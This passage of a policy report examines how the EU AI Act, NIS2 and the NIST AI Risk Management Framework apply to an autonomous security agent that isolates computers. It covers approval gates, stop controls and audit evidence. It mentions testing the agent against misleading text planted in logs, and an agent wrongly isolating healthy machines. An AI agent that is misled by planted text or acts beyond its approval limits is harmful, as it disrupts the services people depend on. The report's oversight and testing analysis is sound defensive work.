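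The agent's own mistakes can be reportable too. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises, among other things, the availability of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the agent wrongly isolates a covered company's order server, and the outage causes severe disruption or financial loss, the company may have to report it.

### Whether the exclusion is justified

The best argument for excluding cybersecurity tools from the high-risk category is that the Act could otherwise make critical infrastructure less secure. Vendors update their products constantly because attackers change their methods. If every spam filter at a water company were classified as high-risk, some vendors might delay updates or stop selling to water companies. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act already regulate security, and most security tools cannot physically hurt anyone.

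Some of these burdens are smaller than they seem. Vendors do the conformity assessment for critical infrastructure themselves, they can plan for some changes in advance, and Article 14 lets an agent act without waiting for approval. But self-assessment weakens the case for ending the exclusion, because a vendor that overestimates its agent would probably make the same mistake in its assessment.

The main weakness of the exclusion is that it depends on a tool's purpose rather than on the harm the tool could do. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The software's purpose was purely cybersecurity, and no attacker was involved. An autonomous agent with permission to isolate computers across a hospital or a power company could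 cause a similar outage by misjudging a single alert.

Ending the exclusion would not have made the CrowdStrike software high-risk at those hospitals, because Annex III does not list hospitals as critical infrastructure. It does not list the example firm's machinery either, and the firm's agent is not part of any machine. So no classification under the AI Act would require the firm's approval gate for workstations that control machinery.

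NIS2 partly fills the gap by making management responsible for proportionate security measures, but it does not specify when an agent must ask for approval, what an approver must see or how to test the stop control. The Cyber Resilience Act does not specify these either, because they depend on how each customer uses the product.

The exclusion is reasonable for agents whose worst mistake is an interrupted office service. It is hard to justify for an agent that can directly start, stop or alter a physical process. Without changing the Act, the Commission could state in the final guidelines that a tool is not "solely" for cybersecurity if its permissions allow it to control equipment whose failure would endanger people. This test would keep the exclusion for the honeypot and most SOC agents but remove it for the turbine agent, however its vendor describes it. It would also give vendors a reason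 to remove permissions that their agents do not need.

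## Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU AI Act. The closest it has to a national reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST, the US standards institute, released on 26 January 2023. It is voluntary and has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. If a vendor advertises its security agent as "NIST AI RMF certified", someone other than NIST issued the certificate, and the buyer has to ask what they tested.

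The framework would prompt the example firm to set a limit on wrong isolations, test the agent against that limit and name somebody who can switch the agent off. It would not specify what the limit should be.

### The four functions and the current version

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes, called subcategories, that an organisation should reach, and groups them into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map covers a particular system's purpose, its setting and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers how the organisation deals with the risks it has found, including incident response.

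NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may select only the entries it needs. A firm that says it follows the framework may therefore have worked through all 72 entries or only six, so an auditor should ask which ones.

Version 1.0 is still current, although NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). These topics have little to do with isolating computers, but the revision could still affect the example firm because Govern 3.2, the entry on human oversight, belongs to a category about workforce diversity, and NIST may move or renumber it. A firm that cites an entry in a contract or a matrix row should quote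 the words and give the version as well as the number.

NIST also writes profiles, which apply a framework to one technology or sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which the power company with the turbine agent should follow.

### The isolation agent, entry by entry

Eleven entries matter most for the example firm's agent:

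| Entry and NIST's wording | Evidence that would satisfy it | What the firm still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" | A list of agents that somebody has compared with login accounts and vendors' invoices | Whether to list each agent's possible actions too |
| Govern 2.1: "Roles and responsibilities and lines of communication" | The accountable person's name and the duty roster; night analysts who know whom to phone | Who may approve a server isolation |
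| Govern 3.2: "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" | The row's autonomy level for each class of action | Which actions get L2 and which L3 |
| Map 1.5: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" | A signed statement of the largest loss the agent may risk without asking | How large that loss may be |
| Map 3.5: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" | The approval gate, with results from planted wrong requests | What share of wrong requests reviewers must refuse |
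| Measure 2.3: "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" | A trial without effect on the firm's own alerts | How many cases, and how many errors |
| Measure 2.4: "monitored when in production" | The policy log, and later verdicts on isolated machines | How often somebody looks, and what they react to |
| Measure 2.6: "it can fail safely" | A test in which somebody stops the policy software and the agent's requests fail | Whether failing safely means isolating nothing |
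| Measure 2.7: "security and resilience" | Attempts to mislead the agent with text planted in a log | Which attacks to try, and how often |
| Manage 2.4: "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" | The stop test with three spare computers | How fast the stop must work, and who may use it |
| Manage 4.1: "incident response, recovery, and change management" | The row's expiry date, and a retest for each new model | How long a grant lasts |

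Some of these entries are easy to satisfy without recording what matters. An inventory with the single line "response agent, owned by the SOC" arguably meets Govern 1.6, but it would not show that the agent can isolate servers through an old script's account. The inventory might also omit the preset responses in the firm's security product, because they follow fixed rules and Govern 1.6 covers only AI systems.

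Map 3.5 is more demanding because it requires human oversight processes to be "assessed" as well as "defined" and "documented". A written gate that nobody has tested meets only the last two requirements. Results from planted requests would provide the assessment.

Measure 2.3 is the entry to cite when a vendor offers a single accuracy figure for all its customers. The firm could use that figure to decide whether a trial is worth the effort, but the figure would not replace the trial.

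Under Manage 2.4, the mechanism has to work when a system's performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Suppose the agent isolates eight healthy workstations in an hour. Nobody intended that, but the policy software lets the agent continue because it is within its limit of ten. Under its row, the firm reopens the grant after ten wrong workstation isolations in a quarter, so the duty manager has to judge whether eight in one hour justify pressing stop. NIST's wording supports pressing it but doesn't require it at any particular number.

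### Who sets the threshold

Measure 2.6 is the closest thing in the framework to a pass/fail test. A firm has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", but the firm sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5.

That choice can determine whether the example firm's agent may isolate servers without approval. After nine server isolations without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on the agent's error rate is 28%. In the earlier cost calculation, acting alone on the order server was worthwhile only if the agent was wrong at most 20% of the time. If the firm sets its risk tolerance at 20%, nine clean cases are too few and the approval gate stays. They would be enough at a tolerance of 30%, and the agent could then isolate servers alone without conflicting with Measure 2.6.

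An auditor can use the framework to examine how the firm arrived at 30%, but not to show that 30% is too high. Map 3.2 covers the "potential costs, including non-monetary costs" of the system's errors. If the firm's own cost estimate supports 20% and its tolerance is 30%, either one of the documents is wrong or somebody has accepted an extra loss. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for such decisions, so the auditor looks for a signature. The auditor also checks when the tolerance was set, because one that moved from 20% to 30% a week after the trial was probably fitted to the results.

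Measure 1.1 requires an organisation to document the risks it will not or cannot measure. For the example firm, one of these is D, the extra loss from a real attack while the agent waits for a person.

### NIST's later work on agents

NIST has several newer projects that deal directly with security or agents, and some have changed their names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore the same as an AI agent, and a contract should identify a NIST publication by its number.

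| Project | Status in early December 2026 | Testable controls for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | No |
| SP 800-53 control overlays | Outline for predictive AI; two agent overlays proposed | Not yet |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Questions to industry and listening sessions | No |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper and two blog posts | No |
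| Guidance on access tokens, with the cybersecurity agency CISA | Final | Yes, but not written specifically for agents |
| Taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (SP 2400-102) | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | No, but it lists attacks to try |

The profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, an older voluntary NIST framework for managing security risks of every kind. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January. NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026, and its *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. The isolation agent falls under the first as a possible target and the third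 as a defender. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft suggests considerations for each of the Cybersecurity Framework's existing outcomes. Someone writing a rule can use these considerations, but an auditor can't fail a firm for disagreeing with them.

The overlays are more promising. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and SP 800-53A explains how to assess each one. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with supplemental guidance, adapted from a standard baseline. NIST has proposed five for AI, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together.

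Progress has been slow. NIST originally aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, which covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores alerts. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October, lists nothing newer, and both agent overlays remain proposals. NIST (2026) assumes in the outline that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, a list of well over a hundred controls. If the agent overlays keep that assumption, a firm without the baseline will have to implement it before applying them.

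An auditor does not have to wait for the overlays, because many existing SP 800-53 controls apply to an agent's account as they do to any other. The least-privilege control limits users and programs to the access their tasks require, so the auditor can log in as the agent and try to change a permission. The control on protecting audit information supports the earlier test in which a SOC administrator tries to delete a log entry. The existing controls fit approval gates less well. The optional dual authorization control requires two authorised people to approve selected commands, but at the example firm the agent proposes a server isolation and one manager approves it. An overlay should specify whether an agent can count as one of the two. It should not, since an attacker who misleads the agent would then need to fool only one person.

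The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched in early 2026, is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury describes a request for information on securing agents, with responses due in March, and virtual listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI.

NIST's work on agent identity is more relevant to the example firm's problem of agents that borrow other accounts' access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Much of this concept paper consists of questions to industry, such as how an enterprise might identify its agents. A NIST post in August drew on the replies and argued that many of the problems "have plagued identity management systems for decades". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management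 Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. NIST's design advice is worth reading before the firm buys a product, but it is not a basis for an audit finding unless the firm has adopted it.

Auditors can already use the final NIST and CISA guidance on tokens, which are temporary digital passes that programs present to prove what they may access. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. An auditor can apply the published criteria for revocation to one step of the stop test, the withdrawal of the agent's credentials.

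On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them. Testers in an adversarial exercise could use it to choose attacks and to report which kinds they did not try.

### How a voluntary framework gains force

The most direct way to use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is in a contract. A clause saying only that the vendor "follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" is almost impossible to breach, because the vendor may choose which entries to follow and set its own tolerances. A more useful clause takes one entry and adds the number the framework leaves out. For Manage 2.4, it might read, "The agent starts no new action more than 30 seconds after a customer presses stop. The vendor tests this before every release and sends the customer the result."

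Government purchasing works similarly on a larger scale. Federal agencies must already apply SP 800-53 controls to most of their information systems, and they pass many of these controls on to their suppliers. Once NIST finishes the agent overlays, agencies could require them of any vendor that sells a response agent to the government, which would also benefit private customers of the same product. Pillsbury expects agent standards to influence procurement requirements and how supervisors treat financial institutions. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use the profile as a benchmark for a firm's diligence. Both are predictions from companies that advise clients on these matters.

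Some state laws already reward the use of NIST's frameworks, though few of them would help with a wrong isolation:

- Texas has had an AI law since 1 January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. But the law mainly prohibits intentional harms, such as AI built to encourage self-harm, and mistaking a server update for malware is not one of them.
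- Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, offered a similar defence for following the AI RMF. It largely excluded cybersecurity tools unless they played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as a person's job or loan. The legislature has since amended the law, so a firm should check the current text.
- Ohio gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53. If criminals stole customers' data while the example firm's agent waited for approval, this defence could matter. It would not apply to a customer who lost money because the order server was offline.

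The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a revision by NIST can, without a vote by the state legislature, change what a company must do to qualify. Federal policy may also weaken such state laws. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress or a court could override such a law.

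US AI policy has also been unstable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government rescinded its 2023 order on AI, and describes a 2026 order that gives NIST a role in another voluntary framework. That framework is for AI companies disclosing their models, so it places no duty on the example firm.

A framework can also matter in court even if no law mentions it. In a negligence case, a customer has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and a widely used framework is evidence of what careful firms do. Courts need not treat following or ignoring it as conclusive. The customer's lawyer could argue that the firm had no tested stop control, although NIST has recommended one since 2023, and the firm could respond with any test results it has.

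Publicly claiming to follow a NIST framework can also create legal risk. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a website statement that the company followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The SEC alleged that internal assessments showed serious gaps. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about the website statement continue, and the SEC dropped the case in November 2025. The lawsuit set no standard for AI agents, but it is a good reason for a firm to record which framework entries it has met before advertising that it uses the framework.

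### Whether it is too general to audit

Critics of the framework can point to the right-hand column of the table above, because two firms could satisfy all eleven entries even if one firm's agent asks before isolating any server and the other's never asks. An auditor who reported only that both firms "align with the NIST AI RMF" would tell the firms' customers very little.

NIST kept the framework general on purpose, and profiles and overlays are meant to supply the detail. A general framework makes sense, because a single national limit on isolations would be wrong for a hospital, a furniture retailer, or both. But most of the detail is not available yet. In January, National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) called the profile "poised to alter security operations," and eleven months later the profile is still a preliminary draft.

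Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is one attempt to fill the gap by linking entries in the NIST framework to specific controls in its own catalogue. For example, it treats Govern 1 as falling within one control and partly overlapping with others. The mapping can save an auditor time, but where the overlap is partial, a firm could pass a control's test and still miss part of what NIST intended. The links also reflect Secure Controls Framework's judgement, not NIST's.

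More detailed controls will also leave the threshold to the organisation. Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which commands need dual authorization. These blanks are still a large improvement on the AI RMF, because an auditor can see at once when one is empty. The most useful thing the agent overlays could contain is probably a sentence such as "The agent may take no more than [number] containment actions in [period] without approval from [role]". NIST could leave the number to each firm, and the blank would make it clear that the firm had to choose one.
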